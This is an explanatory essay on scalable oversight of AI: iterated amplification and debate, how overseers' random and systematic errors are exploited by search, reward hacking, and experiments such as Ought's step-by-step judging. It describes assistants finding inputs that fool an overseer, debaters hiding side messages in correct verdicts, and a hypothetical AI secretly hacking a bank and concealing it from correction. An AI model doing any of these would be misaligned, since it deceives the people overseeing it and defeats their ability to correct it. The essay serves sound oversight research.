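# Whether the safety analysis of AI oversight should centre on the overseer or on the assistants

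## The overseer, the assistants and what a safety analysis holds fixed

AI systems learn from feedback that someone or something has to supply. In Go, the rules determine who has won. Most useful work has no such rule, so developers ask people to demonstrate the task or rate the results. The *overseer* is the person, model or group whose judgment decides what an AI system is rewarded for or allowed to do. This works as long as the overseer can tell good work from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) pointed to tasks "beyond human scale" where it stops working, such as setting economic policy, advancing science or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of the material to judge how well an AI system did them.

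Developers could instead wait for long-run results, but a city finds out only after ten years or so whether it chose the right transit system. They could also reward something easy to measure that usually goes along with good work, such as user satisfaction, but an AI system that pursues high ratings hard enough may learn to deceive or manipulate the users who give them. Developers therefore still need an overseer, even though it is weaker than the system it supervises, and the problem becomes how to help it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of rewarding AI behaviour correctly when people cannot efficiently judge it. The usual approach is to reduce a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably, with AI systems doing much of the reduction. In what follows, an *assistant* is any AI system that helps the overseer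 or whose work the overseer evaluates.

Christiano and colleagues proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a human overseer, H, works with copies of the model being trained, X. Suppose H wants to know where to go on vacation. H splits the question into smaller ones (which places fit the budget, what the weather is like in February, whether a passport will arrive in time), gives each to a copy of X, and combines the replies into an answer. The developers then train X to predict the answers this team produces. The improved X helps H with harder questions, the team's answers get better, and X is trained on those in turn. At first X answers at random and H does all the work. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate H's decisions and takes over most of H's part. Nothing outside this loop marks an answer as correct, so the standard for a good vacation comes only from how H divides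 the question and weighs the replies. The method therefore depends on the assumption that a person with several copies of X can do better than one copy alone.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes *debate*, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of an overseer, called the *judge*. Both debaters state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the one who said the most useful true thing, and the other loses. Asked where to go on vacation, for example, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of argument, not everything relevant to Bali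 and Alaska, and the hope is that a strong opponent would have attacked any weaker point along the way. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it holds, and the judge can rank any two destinations, two moves are enough to find the best one, because Alice loses if she opens with any other. Amplification needs a tree of comparisons to find it, and the depth of that tree grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

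Either method can train a model or check one already in use. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) draws this distinction for scalable oversight in general. In everyday use there is often no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person simply decides whether to accept one model's answer. This resembles *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed. Researchers use consultancy as a comparison for debate.

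### Two sentences one might try to prove

An *overseer-centred analysis* focuses on measuring, reducing or bounding the overseer's errors. It holds fixed the distribution D from which questions and arguments are drawn, and allows the overseer to be wrong in any way. The goal is to prove that the overseer errs with probability at most ε on inputs drawn from D. For the vacation judge, one would collect a thousand ordinary arguments about destinations, with known right answers, and count her mistakes. If she made too many, one would try to improve the judging. Irving and colleagues list remedies such as taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and having judges practise.

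An *assistant-centred analysis* treats the overseer as a fixed rule that turns each transcript into a verdict. It lets the assistants vary over every strategy open to them, however odd. The safety claim is then that no assistant strategy wins with a false claim, or that none does so with more than some small probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a lemma from the theory of debate that shows the pattern. For every true claim of a certain class, the debater who defends it has a strategy such that, whatever the opponent does, the judge rules for the defender with probability at least 2/3. The order of the quantifiers matters, because the defender gets one strategy and it has to work against every opponent.

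A judge can be accurate without overseeing anything. Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately useless scheme in which the assistant chooses which answer to argue for and the judge believes whatever she hears. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. Their own measure compares how the judge responds to truthful and lying assistants. It is the log probability that she gives the true answer after an assistant has argued for it, minus the log probability that she gives the false answer after an assistant has argued for that. A judge who believes a truthful assistant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6 scores about 0.29, while a judge who believes everyone scores zero. This measure covers only the lies that current models tell when instructed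 to, which may not be the worst lies possible.

Each sentence also has its own weakness. Stating ε requires correct answers to compare with, and there may be none for the questions that motivate scalable oversight. A reader raised this objection under the Alignment Forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. A proof about every strategy holds only for the overseer it describes, and Irving and colleagues concede that whether real people judge well enough is an empirical matter. Such a proof also usually covers only the verdict. Holland and colleagues show that a debater with several ways to win can pick the one that also conveys something unrelated to the question, while every verdict stays correct.

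### How overseers go wrong

A *random error* is a slip that a judge might make when tired and would not repeat. Asking her twice more and taking the majority answer removes most of these errors. A *systematic error* recurs whenever a certain kind of input comes up. If a judge believes that travellers to Bali don't need a passport, she will dismiss the objection that they do, however often she is asked, and so will colleagues who share her belief.

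The share of error that is systematic varies with the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Repetition therefore helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500, and an analyst could not tell from an average error rate whether it would help on a given task.

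Other errors rarely come up by chance but matter because something searches for them. Irving and colleagues found such errors in the small experiment that accompanied their proposal. They trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six inked pixels chosen at random, and it got 59.4% right. They then froze the judge and had two programs take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit. The programs searched thousands of continuations before each move, and the liar got credit for an image if any of the nine false digits worked. The honest player still won on 88.9% of the images. The errors were fewer than with random pixels, but they clustered on 8 and 9 instead of being scattered across the digits. The judge was easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8, or a 4 a 9. The rules are the likely cause, because an honest player who may reveal only inked pixels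 cannot point to the blank spot where an 8 would have ink. When the liar no longer had to name its digit in advance, it had more room to search, and the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with the same judge.

None of this requires an assistant that intends harm. Debate rewards whichever player convinces the judge, and Irving and colleagues admit that this sounds uncomfortably like training for deception. Fooling the judge earns no reward in itself, and the hope is that both players will argue for the truth, even if that means arguing for the same answer. But a system under that pressure ends up giving whatever answers most easily win approval, true or not. An assistant that does intend harm is a different problem, because it may behave well through every test and exploit a flaw once, when the result serves it, or it may attack the overseer instead of arguing. In *Automated alignment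 is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the case without harmful intent is bad enough. They expect undetected errors even from AI agents that do safety research with no plan to sabotage it. Optimisation, they write, will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Flaw rate and search effort

Suppose an overseer wrongly approves 0.1% of candidate answers. That error rate is low for a single random candidate, but an assistant that keeps trying is more likely to have an answer wrongly approved. If its N tries are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same formula for the chance that at least one of N samples passes an automatic grader.

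| Candidates wrongly approved | 1 try | 1,000 tries | 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | about 63% | about 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | about 10% | about 39% |

The lower row shows the effect of a tenfold better overseer. The gain is real, but ten times as much searching cancels it. At a flaw rate of 0.01%, 10,000 tries bring the chance back to about 63%. When the flaw rate is small, the chance depends almost entirely on the product of q and N, so an overseer-centred analysis that reports only q leaves out half of what determines the risk. If an assistant-centred analysis considers only whether any winning falsehood exists, the answer is yes in both rows, and the analysis misses the improvement in q.

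The product also appears when assistants search in good faith and submit an answer that the overseer approved. Iyengar compares a real checker with one that accepts right answers equally often but never accepts a wrong one, and proves that with N tries the loss in success is at most N times the average rate at which the real checker accepts wrong answers. With few tries, the real checker does almost as well as the perfect one. With many, the success rate levels off at the share of approved answers that are right, which can be low on hard questions. If only one candidate in a thousand is right, and the overseer approves all of those along with 0.1% of the wrong ones, about half of what she approves is wrong, and more tries will not change that. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar limit in practice on programming tasks,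 with unit tests as the checker. When they penalised wrong programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The table's weak assumption is that tries are independent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If the problems were equally hard and the tries independent, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Iyengar estimates 61% from the measured rates, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems. An overseer's flaws can cluster in the same way. If all of them were in 1% of the questions, with a 10% chance per try there, the average flaw rate would still be 0.1%, but 1,000 tries would succeed on about 1% of questions instead of 63%. An assistant that could steer the conversation towards those questions would succeed nearly every time.

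q also depends on the assistant, not just the overseer. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with a fixed suite of tests, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both models are old now, but the trend across 17 models was close to perfect. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, and found that it is higher for weaker models. The two results are compatible because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but those it does write are harder to catch. An error rate measured with last year's assistants may therefore be too low for this year's.

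Training also differs from the table because its tries are not blind. Each approval makes similar answers more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimizing too hard for a reward supplied by a learned model of human preferences eventually hurt the true objective, both under reinforcement learning and when the system only picked the best-scoring of n samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which performance rises and then falls as the number of samples grows, and attributes the fall to *reward hacking*, earning a higher reward by exploiting errors in the evaluation instead of doing the task better.

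It helps to ask three questions about any study of amplification or debate. Which guarantee were the researchers after, and does it limit the flaw rate, the search or both? Which experiment did they run, and how hard did the assistants in it actually search for a flaw? Which failure got past both the guarantee and the experiment?

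## Iterated amplification: analysing an overseer that can fail or be attacked

In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who works with copies of that same model. If the person's judgment is faulty, the model inherits the fault and the next round builds on it. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2018 proposal, was already writing about this problem in 2016. He required each member of the team to behave *corrigibly*, which meant being honest, volunteering useful information, following instructions, and helping the others notice and correct mistakes. A member could meet this standard and still get some answers wrong. He split the problem into *reliability amplification*, which means reducing failures that happen by chance on any input, and *security amplification*, which means making it harder to find inputs that reliably corrupt the overseer.

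### Failures that strike by chance

Suppose H divides a question into ten parts, and each part is answered wrongly 1% of the time. If one wrong answer is enough to spoil the result, the probability of a bad result is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If each part is itself divided into ten, and each of these smaller parts is answered wrongly 1% of the time, the probability rises to 63%. Amplification by itself therefore makes a system more capable but less reliable, and Christiano warned that a few rounds could bring the failure rate close to 1 even if it starts very small.

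The standard remedy in computing is to do the work three times and take the majority answer. If the three copies fail independently, at least two have to fail for the vote to go wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Ten parts that each go through such a vote give a bad result about 0.3% of the time, below the original 1%. This improvement requires each copy to fail less than about 3.5% of the time. At a failure rate of 5%, the vote brings each part down to 0.7%, but ten parts together fail 7% of the time, so every round makes the system less reliable.

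A majority vote also needs a single right answer for the good copies to agree on, and many questions don't have one. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks among the hundred at random. If the copies with good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, no procedure gets the failure rate below 1%. He therefore proposed that three copies discuss the question, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they approve of. The system picks at random among the most popular suggestions. If the good copies cannot tell good suggestions from bad, the failure rate is still about ε, because the chance that one of the three copies is bad is about 3ε and a random pick selects its suggestion a third of the time. Any ability to recognise good suggestions lowers that rate.

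Christiano added that the copies need roughly equal abilities, because one malicious superintelligence would out-argue two honest humans. Long plans are also a problem, because if the group follows one copy's first step and that copy later fails, the others may not know how to carry on. The three-way vote squares the error rate, but he regarded that as the best case and thought a cut by some constant factor more likely.

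All of this assumes that the failures are independent. If a clever argument persuades one copy of Christiano to sabotage the project, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten. Voting can increase the failure rate. If an input corrupts each copy 90% of the time, a majority of three fails 97% of the time. Majority voting also raised the acceptance of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, though the effect was milder.

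### Making attacks harder to find

Christiano uses *attack* to mean any sequence of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, whether or not anyone designed it. He prefers to measure security more by how hard it is to find an attack than by the share of inputs that are attacks. If finding one is hard enough, nobody will come across it in practice. His analysis falls between the two kinds described in the first section. He locates the fault in the overseer, as an overseer-centred analysis does, but measures it by the effort an adversary would need to exploit it.

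To make "difficult" precise, he imagined being asked to write down a question at random. He might type a random string, or think of an event in his life and ask about it, or repeatedly flip a coin to narrow down the space of possible questions. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he ends up with question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that would come up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of questions a searcher should expect to draw before finding it. Christiano added a rule to the drawing procedure under which, half the time, he draws a question, imagines the group answering it, and writes down one of the subquestions that would arise.

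Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single overseer, and k_0 the complexity of the "foundational" questions, which are too simple to divide further.

1. Suppose k_A is greater than k_0. Every question that cannot be divided is then simpler than the simplest attack, so it is safe to ask.
2. Someone gives the group a question of complexity k_A or more, which may be an attack. The group divides it into simpler pieces, and divides those again, until every piece is below k_A.
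3. No member sees an attack, so every member cooperates. If a group of cooperative members is itself cooperative, the group handles the question safely.
4. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on one member. The developers train a model to imitate the group, build a new group out of copies of that model, and repeat until no attack is simple enough for anyone to find.

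Each of the first three steps needs support. Step 2 needs division to produce simpler questions, and this is where the added rule comes in. "When did it happen?" may come up while the group works out whether some event caused the Great Depression, and also while it works out whether the same event was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Each of these parent questions is another route by which a random draw can reach the subquestion. If every parent has N subquestions, then

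µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Q_i) / 2N,

where the sum runs over all parents Q_i of the subquestion Q′. Take N = 16 and 64 equally likely parents. The subquestion is then at least twice as likely as any one parent, so it is at least one bit simpler. With only ten parents, the formula guarantees less than a third of a parent's probability, which proves nothing. The subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original question, enough that someone who sees only the subquestion could not guess where it came from. The overseer is safer because she lacks context, and the same lack of context will turn out to cost her some of her abilities. Christiano himself was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and hoped that someone would find a better one.

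Step 1 is an empirical claim about people, and Christiano gave rough numbers for it. He had in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had been briefed on every known problem. Someone who tries one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to try 100 million. Christiano still thought it would be easy to test that many, because a single effort can produce a large batch of questions and people need to try only the suspicious ones. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10^8 random questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10^30. He did not know where between the two the first attack would appear.

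In bits, that range runs from about 27 to about 100, so the estimate leaves k_A very uncertain. Even the lower figure may overstate how hard attacks are to find, because Christiano guessed that a little selection would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. If the first attack lay just beyond 10^8 random questions, a searcher who selected that well would need only 10^5 to 10^7 questions. At Christiano's rate, one person could get through 10^5 in half a year, and an automated search would be much faster. The argument therefore depends on step 4 adding many bits, and nobody has measured how many a round adds.

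Step 3 moves from the members to the group, and Christiano conceded that it can fail. Suppose one member asks what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values. Another member then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. If the description is slightly wrong, the answer may include keeping the user from correcting the mistake, although neither question looked dangerous. In a later discussion, Christiano suggested that the second member instead ask what to do given that the description is only a best guess about the user's values. That wording leaves room to check with the user. But a human overseer would have to know that the wording matters, and being sensible might not be enough.

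In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, in a post titled *Prize for probable problems*. Eric Langlois won $3,000 of it with an argument against this same step. A group whose members pass messages and act on them can probably carry out any computation, as can many systems not designed to do so. An attacker could then send an input that works as a program. The group would run it, with each member performing one small, harmless operation, and the output could be anything the attacker liked. Langlois compared this with return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of code already on a computer instead of adding new code. William Saunders added that limiting what each member sees may also keep the group from noticing such an input. Christiano classed the argument as an intuition pump, and it does not prove that every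 useful group is open to this attack. It does show that the analysis cannot stop at k_A, because an input can be harmless to every member and still control the group.

### An overseer who sees only fragments

Christiano's proposal for dividing questions safely is *meta-execution*. Each copy of the agent receives a short message in which pointers stand for most of the content, and decides what to ask about the things the pointers refer to, so no copy looks at the whole input. He explained it with the example of an agent that fails badly whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire".

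Under meta-execution, A instead receives a message such as "the string with list of characters [x]", where [x] is a pointer. A has the string split into words, and a separate copy of A sees each word and can answer questions about it. Other copies assemble the meaning from messages such as "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]". Here [y] points to "does not satisfy the property [z]", and [z] points to "is currently performing action [w]". Together, the copies work out that somebody is not playing solitaire, although no copy has read the three words in a row.

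Filtering out the phrase would be simpler but would not solve the problem, because nobody knows which phrases are dangerous. The method has to remove flaws that the designers have not found and withstand attackers cleverer than they are. Christiano also considered a harder version, in which A fails if it even thinks of the phrase. A copy that reads "not playing so..." might guess the rest and fail at once. He suggested that A make some of its choices at random. An attacker would then have to engineer a situation in which A produces one particular odd phrase despite its randomness, which should be much harder than typing the phrase. A copy might still encounter the phrase by accident occasionally, but voting can deal with such chance failures.

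Arguments are harder to handle than phrases, because someone eventually has to decide whether an argument is good. A can do this indirectly, by asking of each step whether [x] follows from [a] and [b]. Christiano worried about a bad argument that convinces A directly, and also convinces A when A looks at an outline of its own reasoning, and again at an outline of that. Security amplification could never make fooling the system harder than finding such an argument. He could not think of a plausible example, and he was unsure whether an argument that survived so much scrutiny should count as a flaw. He left this case open, although it is the one that matters most for an overseer who judges the work of persuasive assistants.

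Christiano later added a note to his essay saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, he also said a comment had led him to lower his goals for security amplification, though he believed the scheme was still viable in a slightly different form.

An example that Christiano credits to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the approach, shows a drawback of working with fragments. When people who know French read a sentence, a translation comes to mind because of knowledge they can use but cannot state. If no copy of the overseer may read a whole sentence, the copies cannot use that knowledge and the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may know no French and be able only to recommend consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepted this, writing that his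 method in effect replaces the human with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still work out anything that matters, including how to learn French from outside sources.

Dai argued that the same loss would affect corrigibility. People may also need to see the whole situation to use their knowledge of what a request means, what the user would mind, and how to keep the user in control. An overseer built from people who each see only a fragment would then take requests too literally without noticing. Dai thought that learning from other humans would not solve the problem, because large pieces of context could corrupt the human teacher and small pieces would not convey the knowledge. Christiano gave this argument half the prize money.

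Christiano did not accept its conclusion. Dai had described an AI system that, when told to make money for its user, secretly hacks into a bank because it does not know that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and said it would be a failure of corrigibility only if the system kept the hack secret to avoid being corrected. He thought a system could avoid such deliberate evasion without a detailed grasp of human values, and that its other mistakes could then be corrected. The two disagreed about how much a system has to understand to avoid undermining its user, and neither had evidence about that.

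### When the training process is the attacker

Christiano acknowledged that security amplification removes only the flaws that came from the human. It leaves flaws that the learning process introduces and any limits on what the model can represent. It also does not protect an overseer from the agent she is training. For that she needs what he calls *informed oversight*, the ability to find out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. Suppose an agent's job is to protect a computer system, and the overseer rewards it whenever the system appears not to have been attacked. An agent that understands the system better than she does can get the reward by hiding attacks from her. She is safer if she approves only actions whose benefits she can see for herself, but then the agent can't use most of what it knows.

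How exposed the overseer is depends on how X is trained. In the 2018 experiments, X learned only by imitation. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications X would instead learn to maximise a reward supplied by the team. The team then has to evaluate answers that it did not write and that training has favoured because they score well.

Wei Dai objected that this creates an attacker nobody intended. An agent may be thinking about something unrelated to the overseer when its line of thought happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. The flaw leads to high reward, so training strengthens that line of thought. An overseer who can inspect the agent's reasoning might catch an agent that is thinking about how to fool her, which is the usual worry, but here she would find no bad intentions, because the search for the flaw took place in the training process.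 Dai added that a training algorithm searches more crudely than an overseer who looks for good actions herself. She can see when a particular search is getting risky, and can try fewer candidates or leave some out, whereas the designers of a training run have to choose their precautions in advance and apply the same ones everywhere.

Another participant replied that training changes a model gradually, so a team built on an earlier version could inspect the later versions in turn, find where an attack began to form, and retrain from just before that point. Dai objected that a simple process with a great deal of computing power may still find every flaw eventually, and that future training methods may not change models in small steps. The other participant also conceded that the meaning of "look for any attacks" was an open question.

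Christiano himself replied that the overseer's flaws have to be fixed in any case. He mentioned two ways to limit the search, which he called tricky but perhaps helpful: keeping the trained model close to one that only imitates, or finding a compromise between imitation and reward. But he argued that trying many actions and choosing the one with the highest estimated value is a good way to make decisions, and that an AI system that could not do this would lose out to systems that do. Amplification also involves search, because the people in the team look for good answers and the method multiplies their efforts. An overseer who is unsafe under search is therefore unsafe with or without reinforcement learning. He hoped to solve most of the problem with security amplification.

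This answers the suggestion that a gentler form of training could avoid the problem, but it does not show that the flaws can be fixed. It also requires more of security amplification than Christiano claimed for it, since he had said that the method alone would not protect an overseer from the agent she trains. The two positions are compatible only if security amplification makes flaws hard to find and informed oversight gives the overseer whatever the agent knows. Dai also pointed out that dividing a task into subtasks resembles programming, so the team can introduce new bugs as it works, which security amplification is not claimed to remove. The overoptimisation of learned reward models supports Dai's narrower point that reward alone is enough to find an overseer's errors, as do later experiments that train debaters against a frozen judge.

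### An overseer who could not be wrong

In the 2018 paper's experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave H's role to a hand-written program instead of a person, so the experiments are of limited use for studying how an overseer's errors spread. They set five tasks, each on a randomly generated structure: apply a permutation of 64 elements many times, evaluate a variable defined by a chain of assignments, sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label attached to a connected group of points.

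In the permutation task, for example, H finds where an element ends up after 40 applications by asking X where it is after 20, and then asking X where that element ends up after another 20. For a single application, H asks a "primitive question" and gets the correct answer directly, without going through X. H's way of dividing the problem is correct by construction. In several tasks, H also guards against X's mistakes. If the subanswers are inconsistent or inconclusive, H returns a question mark. In the distance task, H gets two suggestions for the first step of the route, checks that each is next to the starting point, and keeps the better one.

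H could therefore pass on a wrong answer if X gave it wrong subanswers, but H had no false beliefs, could not be persuaded of anything, and performed consistently. The only other source of error was H′, the model trained to imitate H using 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task.

The experiments tested whether training stays stable when the team that supplies the answers keeps changing and nobody provides the correct ones. Training was stable, and X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, at about twice the computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification needed only tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to divide a question. Errors compounded a little, but not enough to stop the learning. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at a given depth than X was on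 questions one level shallower, because the team needed several correct subanswers at once. X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitated.

Christiano and colleagues stated that their results give no evidence on whether people can divide real tasks into parts. Their experiments also did not test reliability or security, the two problems in Christiano's essays, because H was correct and nobody sent it hostile questions.

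### Making the overseer fail on purpose

Richard Möhn set out to fill part of this gap. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to take the 2018 system, convert it from imitation to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail on purpose, and see how the overall failure rate changed. He wanted to know when rounds of amplification and training raise or lower that rate, and so whether amplification needs a separate mechanism for reliability. Christiano funded the work, subject to regular reviews at which the funding could end.

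Möhn's first report covers a very small version of the original system on easy tasks, which he could train quickly on his own computer. In one encouraging result, a trained model X became more reliable than its overseer, the team of H′ and copies of X whose answers it had learned from.

This is the opposite of the 2018 finding that X always lags behind the team, probably because Möhn's failures were random. Suppose a team answers a type of question correctly 90% of the time and gives varying wrong answers the rest of the time. A model that learns to give the most common answer will be right nearly always, as if it had taken a majority vote of the team's answers. Christiano had noted a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where an overseer who fails at random 1% of the time shifts the average reward only slightly, so the agent still has reason to avoid very bad actions. If the team gave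 the *same* wrong answer 90% of the time, the model would learn that answer and be wrong more consistently than the team.

Möhn wrote that experiments this small yield few insights. He said his other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his own mistakes, though he was glad to have made those before running anything expensive. He left alignment research in 2020. The experiments he reported use only the original supervised system, so they don't answer the question about reinforcement learning, which was the purpose of the project and the setting of Dai's objection.

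### People judging one step at a time

William Saunders and his colleagues at Ought, a research organisation, put real people in the overseer's place to find out whether a group can judge an argument correctly when each member sees only one step of it (Ought, 2020). They used no machine learning, and human experts did the work that assistants would do.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and then built a case for it either way. In the fullest version, the case was a small tree, with subclaims supporting the main claim and quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated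 the probability that the claim in it was true. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The researchers analysed 49 such trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments in all. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When judges saw the full trees, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, under a scoring rule chosen afterwards to give the best result. Seeing evidence one step at a time therefore helped the group screen out false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones.

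But the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judgments. They had expected pooling to smooth out an occasional slip, but the judges gave very different answers about nearly every step. Each rule they tried ranked the judgments of a step from most to least sceptical, took the one at a chosen rank to stand for the group, and passed the step if that judgment was high enough. The rules differed in the rank they used and in how high the judgment had to be.

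| Judgment that counts | Needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the most sceptical judge) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the median judge added very little. The best rule in the table came close to giving each judge a veto. That makes sense because Ought also found that the judges tended to believe what they read. On most steps their average credence was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but many of these errors were in the same direction. Following the most sceptical judge corrects for the shared credulity, but also rejects many true claims because one person had doubts. The researchers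 picked the best settings after seeing the data, and most other settings did worse, so a new set of reviews might well need a different rule.

The researchers then examined nine false claims that had got through under a fixed rule. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political, that its reception had been politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. None of them showed that he was excited about the *political statement*, and he was actually pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was reaching people.

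The second expert could not point out this gap, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review as rebuttals, and no quotation can show that something is absent. The honest player in the digit experiment had the same problem because it could not point to blank space. In other cases, the evidence for a rebuttal existed but was scattered through the review. For example, a claim that a film was about high-school activists was supported with quotations about "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The review made clear in several places that these were adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation could show it.

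Saunders and his colleagues suggested allowing rebuttals in the critic's own words, simplifying the steps, and building larger trees, and they expected deeper trees to be more accurate. Their data do not show whether even two levels are better than one. Many steps still required subtle judgments about wording and relevance, so the trees had not reached anything like Christiano's foundational questions, which are supposed to be too simple to get wrong in a way that matters. More levels might bring the steps closer to that, but would also give the group more chances to make mistakes. If each sound step had an independent one-in-ten chance of being rejected by the judges, about a third of true claims would already fail in trees of four steps, roughly the average size here.

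The figures also come from false cases that an expert wrote only once, without testing them on judges and improving them, and with no reward for getting them accepted. Saunders and his colleagues therefore measured how often people miss a flaw in an argument that nobody has optimised to fool them. An AI assistant trained on the judges' verdicts would have thousands of attempts to find the steps they misjudge.

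## Debate proofs that take the judge as given

In Ought's experiment, the judges had to assess every step of an argument, because any of them might be the faulty one. In debate, a second AI system is rewarded for finding that step and showing it to the judge. Debate theorists assume that the judge can settle a single small step correctly, then work out what two debaters could make her conclude about an argument far too large for her to read.

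### One leaf of a very large tree

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then worked out which problems a debate in front of H can solve. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. H alone can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes a solution and H only checks it, the range extends to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even when hard to find.

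An opponent extends the range further. Suppose Alice makes a statement x in support of her answer to question q, and Bob makes one reply y. Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a statement x such that H rules for her whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook theorem already turns every PSPACE problem into a formula of this kind, and the debaters only have to play the formula out. A computer can reuse memory, so a PSPACE computation may run for exponentially many steps. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

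Irving and colleagues illustrate the argument by counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Bob disputes one half, and she then splits that half the same way.

| Range | Alice's count | Her split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
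| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The judge looked at only one of the tree's 16 leaves. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but if her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves must be wrong too, so Bob can follow the error down to a single leaf. If she had said six and answered truthfully throughout, Bob would have had nothing to dispute. For numbers up to 2^1000, the debate would take 1,000 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

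Bob has to know at every level which half contains the error. For the larger problem, the best method Irving and colleagues knew of takes around 2^500 steps, which no real debater could carry out. The theorem avoids this limit by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also allows H to be chosen to suit the problem, so H cannot be biased or mistaken in the way a person can. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and took it to indicate that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They left open whether people are above that threshold.

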